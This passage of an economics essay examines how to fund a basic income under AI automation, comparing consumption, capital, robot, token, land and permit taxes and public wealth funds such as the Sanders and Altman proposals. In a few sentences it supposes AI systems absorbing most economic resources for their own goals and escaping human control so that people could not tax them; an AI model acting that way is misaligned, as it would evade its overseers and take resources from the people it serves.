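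Linking the payment to prices also protects recipients less when rents rise, because official price indices follow average spending. If housing costs double while everything else becomes 25% cheaper, the two changes cancel out for an average household that spends 20% of its budget on housing. Measured inflation is then zero and the payment stays at $12,000, but a recipient who spends half of it on rent would need $16,500 to live as before. A price index based on what recipients buy would reflect this increase. Linking the payment to capital income would also offset some of the increase if the law counted rent from land as capital income, because the payment would then rise when landlords charged more.

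## Choosing what to tax

A payment linked to capital income needs a tax that can collect some of that income. The choice of tax affects how fast the economy grows, who keeps the machines, and who ultimately pays, since the people taxed can often pass the cost on to others.

### Normal returns and rents

The normal return is the profit investors require to make an investment, including compensation for its risk. Rent is any profit above that. Suppose investors require 5%, and a company's $100 million data centre earns $12 million a year. Of that, $5 million is normal return and $7 million is rent. If the government takes half of the rent, the company still earns 8.5% and would still have built the data centre. If it takes half of all profit, a second data centre that would have earned 5% before tax would earn only 2.5% after it, so investors would not fund it.

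A cash-flow tax can isolate rent, which doesn't appear as a separate line in a company's accounts. The company deducts the full cost of an investment immediately and can't deduct interest. At a rate of 30%, the government in effect puts up $30 of every $100 invested and takes 30% of whatever comes back. If $105 comes back a year later, the government collects $31.50, which is its $30 plus 5%, and the investor earns 5% on the other $70. If $150 comes back, the government collects $13.50 more, which is 30% of the additional $45, the rent.

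For this to work, the government has to share losses as fully as gains, which is difficult to arrange. High profits can also be a reward for risk. If ten people each put $1 million into AI start-ups, and nine lose everything while the tenth gets back $15 million, the group has made 50%. A tax that took 60% of the winner's profit and gave no relief for the others' losses would leave the group with $6.6 million, less than the $10 million it invested.

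### Why taxes on wages run out

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how the best mix of taxes changes as machines replace workers. People in their model differ in productivity and starting capital. The government can tax wages, spending, the normal return on capital, and the capital people already own, and it pays everyone the same sum. Output is AK^αL^(1−α), where α is capital's share of income. Adding machines doesn't change α in this function, so Korinek and Lockwood represent automation by raising it.

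A wage tax at rate τ collects τ(1 − α) of output. It also discourages work, which shrinks output in proportion to (1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)), where ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. The rate that raises the most money, and the share of output it raises, are:

best rate = 1 ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

The table uses an ε of 0.5 as an illustration.

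| Capital's share of income | Wage tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 85% | 93% | 14% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

The best tax rate on labour income rises as less output depends on whether people work, but revenue can never exceed labour's share of income. Revenue collapses relative to the size of the economy, though it could still be large in absolute terms. If output had grown a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal all of today's GDP, but the government would be taking nearly everything workers earned.

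### A tax on spending

Korinek and Lockwood would make up most of the lost revenue with a consumption tax, such as a sales tax. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. Over a lifetime, with future sums discounted at the market interest rate, a household that pays a tax of t on top of every price has this budget:

(1 + t) × consumption = starting wealth + wages + government payments

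Dividing both sides by 1 + t gives the budget of a household that pays no consumption tax but loses a fraction t/(1 + t) of everything on the right. A 25% consumption tax therefore works like a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, with government payments adjusted to match. Someone with $100 in savings and $100 in wages can buy goods worth $160 under either tax.

The consumption tax also doesn't reduce the return on saving. If she waits a year and earns 5% interest, she can buy 5% more, or $168 worth of goods. A 30% tax on interest would cut her return to 3.5% a year, and after 30 years her savings would buy 35% less than without the tax. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government could abolish any tax on the normal return, raise the consumption tax instead, and leave nobody worse off. Their proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes,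 but neither assumption fits someone who expects to lose her job to a machine.

Much of the redistribution comes from existing wealth. A new consumption tax reaches this wealth gradually, as owners spend it. A direct levy would reach it faster, but savers would fear a second levy, and many people would call it expropriation.

American taxes come to about 25% of GDP. Because people consume about two thirds of national income, Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all of them. By the same arithmetic, a UBI costing 10% of GDP would need another 15 percentage points. Recipients would pay this additional tax too, so their $12,000 would buy only what about $10,400 buys today.

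If nobody earned wages, the tax could in theory make everyone's consumption almost equal without giving anyone a reason to save less. At a tax rate of t, each person's consumption would be a weighted average of what her own capital would have bought without the tax, with weight 1/(1 + t), and the average for everyone, with weight t/(1 + t). Suppose one person can spend $100 a year from her capital and another has nothing. A 100% tax would leave them with goods worth $75 and $25, and a 900% tax would leave them with $55 and $45.

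With a 900% tax, people could save nine tenths of the price by hiding a purchase, so they would barter, buy on the black market, or make things at home. The economic loss from such distortions tends to grow with the square of the tax rate, as Korinek and Lockwood note. Their response is partly to tax some goods more than others, such as those people use alongside untaxed goods. If that isn't enough, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on the normal return to capital, because a small one redistributes income immediately and hardly affects saving. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is less worried, since a very rich economy could pay for its government with fairly low consumption taxes.

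### When people no longer consume most of the output

A consumption tax raises little if owners reinvest almost everything. A UBI funded by a 15% consumption tax would need a 100% tax if consumption fell from two thirds of GDP to a tenth. In the extreme case, AI systems absorb most of the economy's resources for purposes that give people nothing to consume. That could happen because the systems pursue growth for its own sake, or because a few owners already have everything they want and let their AI companies keep expanding. Korinek and Lockwood would make a tax on AI capital the main source of revenue only at that stage.

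They compare the problem to harvesting a tree that keeps growing. Suppose AI systems own all the capital, K. Once they have spent what they want on their own goals, the remaining capital and output come to GK at the end of the year. The government takes a fraction τ of this for people to consume:

consumption = τGK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)GK

Capital therefore changes by a factor of (1 − τ)G each year, and people consume τGK₀[(1 − τ)G]^t in year t, where K₀ is the starting capital. People value consumption by its logarithm, and they count each year's consumption as worth β times as much as the previous year's. Adding up all future years and dropping every term that the tax doesn't affect, the government should maximise:

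ln(τ) ÷ (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking more now, and the second is the loss from slower growth. At the best rate, a slightly higher tax adds as much to the first as it subtracts from the second:

1 ÷ [(1 − β)τ] = β ÷ [(1 − β)²(1 − τ)]

This simplifies to τ = 1 − β. If people discount the future by about 4% a year, β is 0.96 and the best tax is 4%.

A 4% tax on capital is much heavier than it sounds because it applies to the entire capital stock, not just to profits. If $100 of capital grows to $120, the government takes $4.80, or 24% of the gain. If it grows to only $105, the government takes $4.20, or 84% of the gain.

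The 4% rate also depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If people care more about keeping consumption steady over time than that assumption implies, fast growth is a reason to tax more now, since later years will be rich anyway. Korinek and Lockwood give an example in which capital grows 20% a year before tax and the best tax rate is about 11%. If capital doubled every year, the same formula would give 31%.

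Today's corporate income tax could be a starting point, but companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the normal return. A harvesting tax would have to cover that return. Weinzierl raises a more basic doubt about whether AI systems that have escaped human control would let people tax them. He sees less of a problem if people are still in charge. Most countries already tax dividends and profits despite economists' advice, and he argues that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate.

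### Progressive taxes on capital and inheritances

Trammell would tax capital heavily even while people still own all of it. He agrees that a flat consumption tax with equal payments is efficient in a fully automated economy, but it doesn't stop ownership from concentrating.

In the earlier example, two families earn 20% on their capital, and one saves everything while the other saves three quarters. If they keep saving the same fractions, the consumption tax changes neither family's growth rate, so their fortunes diverge as fast as before. The first family pays no tax because it spends nothing. Equal payments slow the divergence, since poorer people can save some of the money. But the most determined savers still end up with nearly all the capital, even if everyone's consumption is fairly equal.

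To prevent this, taxes have to take a larger fraction of larger fortunes over time. In the example, a yearly tax of about 4.2% on the first family's capital, and none on the second's, would keep the ratio between their fortunes constant. A progressive tax on spending could also work in theory, but rich families might put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate. Trammell thinks spreading economic power is the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Someone who cared only about equal incomes could have the state own everything, benefit from economies of scale, and share out the proceeds.

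Trammell would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to use. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than taxing the living would. However, an inheritance tax would reach much less wealth if trusts held family fortunes for centuries or people lived far longer, both of which he considers possible.

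He also proposes a minimum spending rate. American foundations already have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but with returns of 20% they would still grow quickly. If the government confiscated whatever people failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a limit.

### Who pays a tax on capital

A tax on capital would reduce growth more after full automation than it does today. When growth depends on better labour-saving technology, lower saving makes an economy poorer but doesn't permanently slow it, whereas it does once machines build more machines. If capital earns 20% a year and owners reinvest all of it, a 25% tax on that income cuts annual growth from 20% to 15%, assuming that recipients spend the money. After 50 years, the economy is less than an eighth of the size it would have been without the tax.

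Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of the tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. A 20% tax leaves them with 4%, so they build fewer machines until scarcity pushes the pre-tax return up to 6.25%. Owners then earn 5% again, while workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. With Korinek and Lockwood's production function, and ignoring depreciation, the tax multiplies wages by:

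(1 − tax rate)^(α/(1 − α))

Wages eventually fall by 11% if capital receives a third of all income, and by 28% if it receives 60%. Giving workers all the revenue wouldn't quite compensate them. In the first case, workers received $66.70 out of every $100 that the economy used to produce. They now receive $59.60 in wages and $6.00 in payments.

Albrecht sees a contradiction in Trammell's argument. The case for runaway inequality relies on capital growing quickly wherever returns are good, but capital that responds so readily will also shrink quickly when the government taxes it. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their investments to other countries, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

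He is right about an economy in which most people live on wages, at least for taxes on the normal return. At first, the owners of existing machines pay the tax, but over decades the cost shifts to workers. His argument fails under full automation, where each extra machine earns about as much as the last, however many there are. If that return is 20%, making fewer machines doesn't raise it, so a 25% tax leaves owners with 15%, and savers who want only 5% keep investing. The owners bear the tax, and people without wages gain from the payments, although slower growth eventually makes those payments smaller than they could have been. This suggests relying on taxes on consumption and rent while wages still matter, and taxing capital more as wages disappear.

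### Taxes on particular parts of the AI economy

Many politicians prefer to tax something visibly connected to AI. Such taxes also have a procedural advantage in the United States. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while other AI laws often need a supermajority. The table compares the main tax options.

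| Tax on | What officials measure | How companies could avoid it | Who is likely to pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Number or value of robots | Relabel machines, or combine several into one | Customers, and workers in firms that use robots |
| Compute | Chips owned, or calculations performed | Move data centres, or use chips that the law doesn't cover | AI users |
| Tokens | Customers' bills, or units of text | Bundle AI with other products, or run models privately | AI users and AI companies |
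| Electricity | Metered use, or capacity reserved | Move data centres | AI users |
| Land | Value of the site without its buildings | Dispute the valuation | Whoever owns the land when the tax is announced |
| Building robots and compute | Permits | Build in secret | Investors, and customers who pay more |

**Robots.** Growiec and colleagues list Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) among the economists who have studied a tax on robots. The usual argument for a robot tax is that governments tax wages more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker would accept $45,000, but taxes raise her employer's cost to $50,000. The employer will choose a robot that costs $48,000, even though the worker is cheaper for society. Either a robot tax or a lower tax on wages would correct this.

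A robot tax could also encourage inventors to develop tools that help workers. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument for the early years but expect it to fail once human labour has lost most of its value. They would keep a robot tax in reserve as a source of revenue because it discourages investment. They would rather tax robot services that households buy, such as cleaning or personal care. That also makes it less important to decide which machines, such as dishwashers, count as robots. South Korea avoided this question because its policy, often described as the first robot tax, worked through a tax credit for investment in automation.

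**Compute.** Chips and data centres are also productive capital, so Korinek and Lockwood mostly reserve compute taxes for the stage when AI systems absorb much of the economy. They make an exception for chip makers with large monopoly profits, because the government could tax those profits without discouraging production. Growiec and colleagues favour compute taxes more because nearly all income eventually goes to hardware in their model, so the tax base would grow with the need for the tax.

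Counting calculations would be less reliable than counting chips, because a company could halve its tax by finding a way to produce the same answer with half the calculations.

**Tokens.** A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would tax tokens at a percentage of their price, added to the customer's bill. Only AI companies above a revenue threshold would have to collect the tax, and only from final consumers. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, which would help countries with no AI companies of their own.

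Cloud providers would check the token count against their own records. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the audits would work today. A company can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or generate reasoning that the customer never sees. A business that runs an open model on its own chips has no bill to tax.

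A tax set as a percentage of the bill needs little of this auditing, because officials can collect it like any other sales tax. They need token counts only if the charge is a fixed amount per token, as the investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow have proposed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* objects that a provider could change what counts as a token, and that the number of tokens doesn't track the value AI creates. A fixed charge would also become a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% when a million tokens cost $10, but 100% when they cost $1. A percentage tax avoids that problem, but it collects nothing from a free chatbot funded by advertising.

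Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which would make firms less eager to replace workers. But their version exempts business use, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would not pay it. Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax because of that exemption, which makes it a small consumption tax that does not tax investment.

Growiec and colleagues expect a tax on AI's cognitive work to eventually raise little revenue. In the earlier example of their model, the share of income going to cognitive work fell from 60% to about 1.5% as hardware became scarce. If AI did all of that work, revenue from a 20% tax on it would fall from 12% of GDP to 0.3%. They study how much the tax can redistribute in the long run, while Korinek and Lockwood study how much harm it does.

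Their prediction also covers only what people pay for the software itself. A customer's bill for tokens includes the cost of chips and electricity, so a tax on the whole bill would still raise money after hardware became the bottleneck. But a general consumption tax at the same rate would raise more, because it would also cover the cars and meals that AI helped to make.

**Electricity.** Utilities already meter electricity, which makes it much easier to tax than robots. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax that Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in America tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Revenue from such a tax could compensate local residents. In Ohio, the utility AEP told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on electricity use would encourage companies to use less, while a tax on reserved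 capacity would discourage them from reserving more than they need.

An electricity meter doesn't show whether a server is running a chatbot or an ordinary website. If a data centre becomes twice as efficient, it also pays half as much electricity tax for the same work. That is good if the tax is meant to save energy, but it leaves less money for a UBI.

A land tax can't reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad. Landowners can't easily pass the tax on either, because tenants are already paying as much as the site is worth to them. Suppose a site earns $1,000 a year in rent and investors want a 5% return, so it sells for $20,000. A permanent tax of $500 a year cuts the price to $10,000. The current owner bears the entire loss, and later buyers still earn 5%. The tax would be hard on poorer homeowners, who hold much of their wealth in property, unless the basic income made up for it.

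Valuers have to separate the value of the land from that of buildings and other improvements, such as irrigation. The tax can't take more than the land earns. Trammell puts the income from all natural resources at no more than about 5% of total income, which is half the cost of paying every American adult $1,000 a month. Urban land would raise that limit, because people pay a lot to live and work near each other. Korinek and Lockwood would treat other things in fixed supply the same way, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits, and datasets that nobody can reproduce.

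**Permits to build.** The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would limit how many robots and AI chips companies could build. *Plan A by AI 2040* explains that governments would confine AI-run industry to monitored zones, let production grow no more than fourfold a year, and auction tradable permits. The proceeds would pay for a citizens' dividend, which the scenario puts at $45,000 in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs in the scenario by 2036–37.

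A company will bid as much for a permit as the profit it expects to make above the normal return. If a robot costs $50,000 to build and should earn $250,000 in present value, the company will pay up to $200,000, about the price in the scenario. The limit creates this extra profit by keeping robots scarce, and the auction collects it for the public. Customers pay more and the economy grows more slowly, but workers who compete with robots may keep their wages for longer.

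The American limit in 2032 is 80 million robots. If the government sold that many permits in a year at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $46,800 for each of today's residents. That would cover the dividend even without compute permits. But $16 trillion is half of current American GDP, so the plan depends on enormous economic growth. In the scenario, output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, despite the limits.

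Growiec and colleagues regard the scheme as a tax on capital combined with a UBI. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies pay before they build and officials closely watch the zones. But China and the United States would have to agree on what counts as a robot and how many each country could have. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, since limits based on population would reduce China's lead, while limits based on existing robots would preserve it.

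Ordinary consumer chips could also become a loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, Plan A would require permits for those chips too, or a redesign that made them useless for training AI. A government that relied on permit sales might also be tempted to loosen the limit whenever it needed money, even though the limit is mainly meant to slow AI down.

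## Building a public fund that owns shares in AI companies

A government can also share in the income from capital by owning some of it. If it holds shares in AI companies, it receives part of any dividend, and its shares gain value when investors expect higher profits, but it loses money when the companies do badly. Alaska and Norway have run public investment funds for decades, and in 2026 American politicians on both the left and the right proposed one for AI.

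### How the oil funds work

Alaska owns much of the land its oil comes from, so oil companies pay it royalties. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can't spend this principal without amending the constitution again. The fund's managers invest around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies. State law now limits yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Legislators divide the money between public services and a dividend for each resident.

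Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national fund. His summary of the act puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. A 5% withdrawal would come to about $6,000 per resident, well above the $1,000 dividend, so most of the money now pays for public services.

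Norway saves all of the state's net income from oil and gas, which comes from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits and from the state's own stakes in the industry. The central bank invests the money entirely abroad, which keeps it from pushing up Norwegian prices and means a slump in Norway needn't hurt the fund. The bank buys small stakes in thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any of them. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, which is the return it expects after inflation. That money goes into the ordinary budget, and nobody receives a dividend.

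Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, put Norway's fund at $2.2 trillion and report that it now contributes more to the budget than oil does. The fund is worth about $390,000 per Norwegian. The United States would need a fund of more than $130 trillion to match that amount per person.

Both funds started with oil that the state already controlled. Companies couldn't move the oil, and it sold for far more than it cost to extract, so the state could take much of the rent without stopping production. It then exchanged one risky asset for thousands of others. AI companies, however, belong to private investors, and much of their value depends on profits they haven't made yet. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши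 оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because companies trained it on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people created. This is a reasonable argument for paying the public something, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half or why it should all go to Americans when people all over the world created the material.

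### The American proposals

Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to all adult citizens every year. He started with companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion, and assumed that both values would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce them by 15%. Each of 250 million adults would then get about $13,500 a year. That total is correct under his assumptions, but only about $5,100 of it would be cash. The rest would be shares, which people would have to sell if they needed the money to pay rent.

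In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a Public Wealth Fund. According to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and distribute the returns directly to citizens. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The follow-up so far has been research. In August the company awarded grants to 14 independent projects, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

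In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had since made a more specific proposal, to give the government 5% of OpenAI provided that Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta gave similar stakes (cited in Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). None of the other companies had shown signs of joining (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*), and no deal had emerged by early December.

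Sanders wants ten times as much, through a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January. In December, Sanders promised to reintroduce a different bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI work, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

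President Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. In early June he said he would probably meet AI companies to discuss a "partnership" with the public, though The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* found no clear legal mechanism for it. Later that month he said a stake would make Americans rich, according to Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*. By the autumn, when TIME asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, his answer was "I might". He defended the 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

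### Buying the shares

The government could buy shares on the market. The Fulcrum suggests selling 10-year Treasury notes every month and investing the money for a decade. Suppose the government borrows $1 trillion at 4% and the shares return 7%. After interest, it has $30 billion a year to distribute, or about $88 for each of 340 million residents. If the shares instead fall 40%, they are worth only $600 billion, but the government still owes $1 trillion.

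The extra return is therefore mostly a reward for taking risk. Households that already own shares gain little from having the government take more risk for them. But more than 40% of American families own no shares, and a public fund would give them returns they don't get now.

When the government buys shares, taxpayers also risk paying too much. Fortune (2026) warned that the government might invest in very unprofitable start-ups just before they went public. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November, below the roughly $1.4 trillion the company had hoped for (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). A 5% stake at the November price would cost $62.5 billion. If the price then fell 60%, the loss would be about $110 per resident.

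A government that spread its purchases over ten years would be less likely to buy everything at the peak, but it would own little if a fast takeoff began early in that period. Nobody knows whether today's prices are too high or too low, so a reasonable compromise is to buy some shares now and the rest on a fixed schedule that officials can't easily change.

### Taxing companies in shares

A tax paid in shares lets a public fund acquire stock without buying it, and even a company with no profits can pay it. Under the Sanders bill, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury. The company would keep its cash, but its existing owners would then own only half of it.

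The fund would own half of every AI company, so if the companies lost value, it would bear half of the loss. Sanders's office is wrong to claim that the companies would bear the losses and the government wouldn't. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would still be no worse off than without them, unless it had come to depend on the dividend.

Critics quoted by The Center Square object that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. It could also seriously hurt investment at home, because whenever a company issued new shares to investors or employees after the first tax, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free.

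Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. It raises $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre that will add $10 billion to its value. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund still owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves the original private shareholders with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before, even though the data centre was worth what it cost. They gain only if it adds more than $20 billion, twice its cost.

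Reinvested profits and loans don't trigger the rule, so an established company like Google could avoid much of the damage, but OpenAI could not, because it loses money and pays for its growth partly by selling new shares. A fairly simple fix is for the fund to pay for its half of any new shares. In the example, the fund would put in $5 billion and new investors the other $5 billion, and the original shareholders would gain from any data centre worth more than it cost.

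Even then, the tax would affect companies that don't exist yet, because it would apply once to every new AI company whose annual sales passed $200 million. Founders would know from the start that they would lose half their shares if they succeeded. If a company worth $4 billion had sales just under $200 million, winning one more customer could lose its owners $2 billion.

Altman's version would take shares gradually. At 2.5% a year, the original owners would keep 78% of a company after ten years and about half after 27. But if investors expect a return of 5%, the tax takes half of it every year, and much of what it takes is the normal return that persuades people to invest. Altman himself recognized that companies would also have a reason to pay out cash instead of investing it, because money paid to shareholders escapes later rounds of the tax.

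### Accepting shares as a gift

If companies donate shares, the government doesn't have to buy them or fight a legal battle over a forced transfer, but the companies may expect something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. If a company gave away 5% of its shares and the government in return dropped a rule that would have cut the company's value by 10%, its owners would be better off.

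Altman's condition that every leading company join makes sense for OpenAI, whose shareholders would otherwise give up 5% while their rivals gave up nothing. It also lets any one company block the plan by refusing. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a government stake. Anthropic has since pledged 5% of its shares to its own fund instead.

### Which companies to include

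A fund that owned shares only in the makers of AI models could miss most of the income. In Growiec and colleagues' model of full automation, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips, robots and other hardware. The Sanders bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 calculations.

Many of these companies also have businesses outside AI. The bill would give them 90 days to split off their AI business, so that the public would get half of that business alone. Ninety days looks far too short for a company like Google, which uses the same data centres for AI, search and video. Such a company would also have strong reasons to leave as much value as possible in the part that the tax didn't reach.

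Including firms that use AI, as OpenAI suggests, avoids having to decide what counts as an AI company. It would also pay off if AI turned out like the railways, whose customers gained more than their owners. But a fund spread over the whole stock market would gain less if a few AI companies captured most of the profits.

### Who votes the shares

The Sanders fund would cast half the votes at every large AI company, enough to block any decision that needs a majority. It would receive a proportional share of each class of stock, including any that gives founders extra votes. A seven-member commission would choose the fund's representatives on company boards. These representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency, even where this reduced profits.

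The seven commissioners would hold a lot of power. The president would appoint them from lists from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so a party that controlled both chambers would write every list. One party could hold up to four of the seven seats, which is a majority. Commissioners might press a company to build its next data centre in a swing state, or to favour a friendly supplier. The bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, and the president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. These rules would expose some abuses but would not prevent them.

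Ownership could also make the government a weaker regulator. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting a model's release. A larger stake would make this conflict much stronger. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and at a 4% payout everyone's dividend would fall by about $82 a year. If the fund held only 5% of OpenAI, the dividend would fall by less than a dollar. The government already has a milder version of this conflict because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, but voters don't receive that money as a personal payment they would notice shrinking.

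Sanders would use the fund's votes to make companies safer. This could work under commissioners who cared about safety, but a later commission could use the votes to push companies to move faster. If the aim is only to share income, the fund could hold shares without votes, or hold small stakes as Norway's fund does. Private shareholders would still have a reason to demand dividends, and the fund would receive the same dividend per share.

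### Spreading the risk

Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. In an AI crash, tax revenue and retirement savings would fall at the same time as the dividend, and many people who build data centres would lose their jobs.

AI shares have one advantage as insurance that a fund owning only food companies and apartment buildings would lack. If AI replaces workers, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the dividend will rise when people lose their wages. If AI falls short of expectations, most people will still have their jobs and need the dividend less.

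The argument is weaker if the crash causes a recession, or if the profits go to companies the fund doesn't own. A mix of AI and other shares is safer. The fund could start with AI shares and gradually sell some to buy others, as Norway used oil revenue to buy a global portfolio. Selling 5% of a $7 trillion holding each year would mean finding buyers for $350 billion of shares, so diversifying would take many years. The Sanders bill doesn't require the commission to diversify.

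### How much the fund could pay

A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation and pays out 4% grows by about 1% a year, roughly enough to keep up with a slowly growing population. The table shows how much each of 340 million residents would receive from a 4% payout. The $800 billion figure is Hill and Menke's estimate of the value of a 5% stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

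| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per resident | After a 60% crash | If the shares rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March 2026 | $42.6 billion | $5 | $2 | $25 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November 2026 | $62.5 billion | $7 | $3 | $37 |
| 5% of six large companies | $800 billion | $94 | $38 | $471 |
| Sanders's 50% | $7 trillion | $824 | $329 | $4,118 |

Even the Sanders fund would distribute only $280 billion a year, about 9% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month. To cover the whole cost, it would have to grow almost twelvefold. If the shares returned 20% a year after inflation, a fund that paid out 4% would grow by 16% a year and reach that size in about 17 years. The government could raise the payout sooner, but the fund would then grow more slowly.

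Hill and Menke dismiss Altman's plan partly because they assume the government would use up the fund. In their example, the government sells a tenth of the original shares each year for ten years, raising about $1.4 trillion if prices rise 10% a year. A government with a 5% stake could instead withdraw 4% of the fund a year and keep it indefinitely, though the payments would start at only $94.

The fund also needs cash to pay people, and many AI companies pay small dividends or none. If companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the Sanders fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per resident. The bill sets the payout at 5%, but no payment may require the fund to sell shares. To pay each resident close to $1,000, the commission would have to sell some shares anyway or press companies for bigger dividends, which would leave those companies less to invest.

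Basing payouts on the fund's average value over several years can soften the drop in payments after a crash, but it uses up more of the remaining fund. Suppose a $7 trillion fund falls to $2.8 trillion and stays there. If the payout is 4% of the average value over five years, each recipient's first payment after the crash is $725, compared with $329 under a rule based on the current value. But the fund would be paying out 8.8% of what it had left. The Sanders bill averages values over only a single year, so a long slump would soon reduce payments. The government could use taxes to guarantee a minimum payment, but tax revenue would probably be falling too.

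### One fund or an account for everyone

The government could also give the shares to individuals instead of keeping them in one fund. According to GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman argued at a seminar that year that someone who owns a share of Amazon is pleased when the price rises, while someone who received cash resents its founder for getting richer. The tax economist William Gale said there that people would probably be more likely to save shares than cash, so many families could build up assets over ten or twenty years, though he expected little difference in the short run.

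Trump Accounts, a new US investment scheme for children, could be used to distribute shares in AI companies. The Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically, and donors could in theory put company shares into their accounts, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

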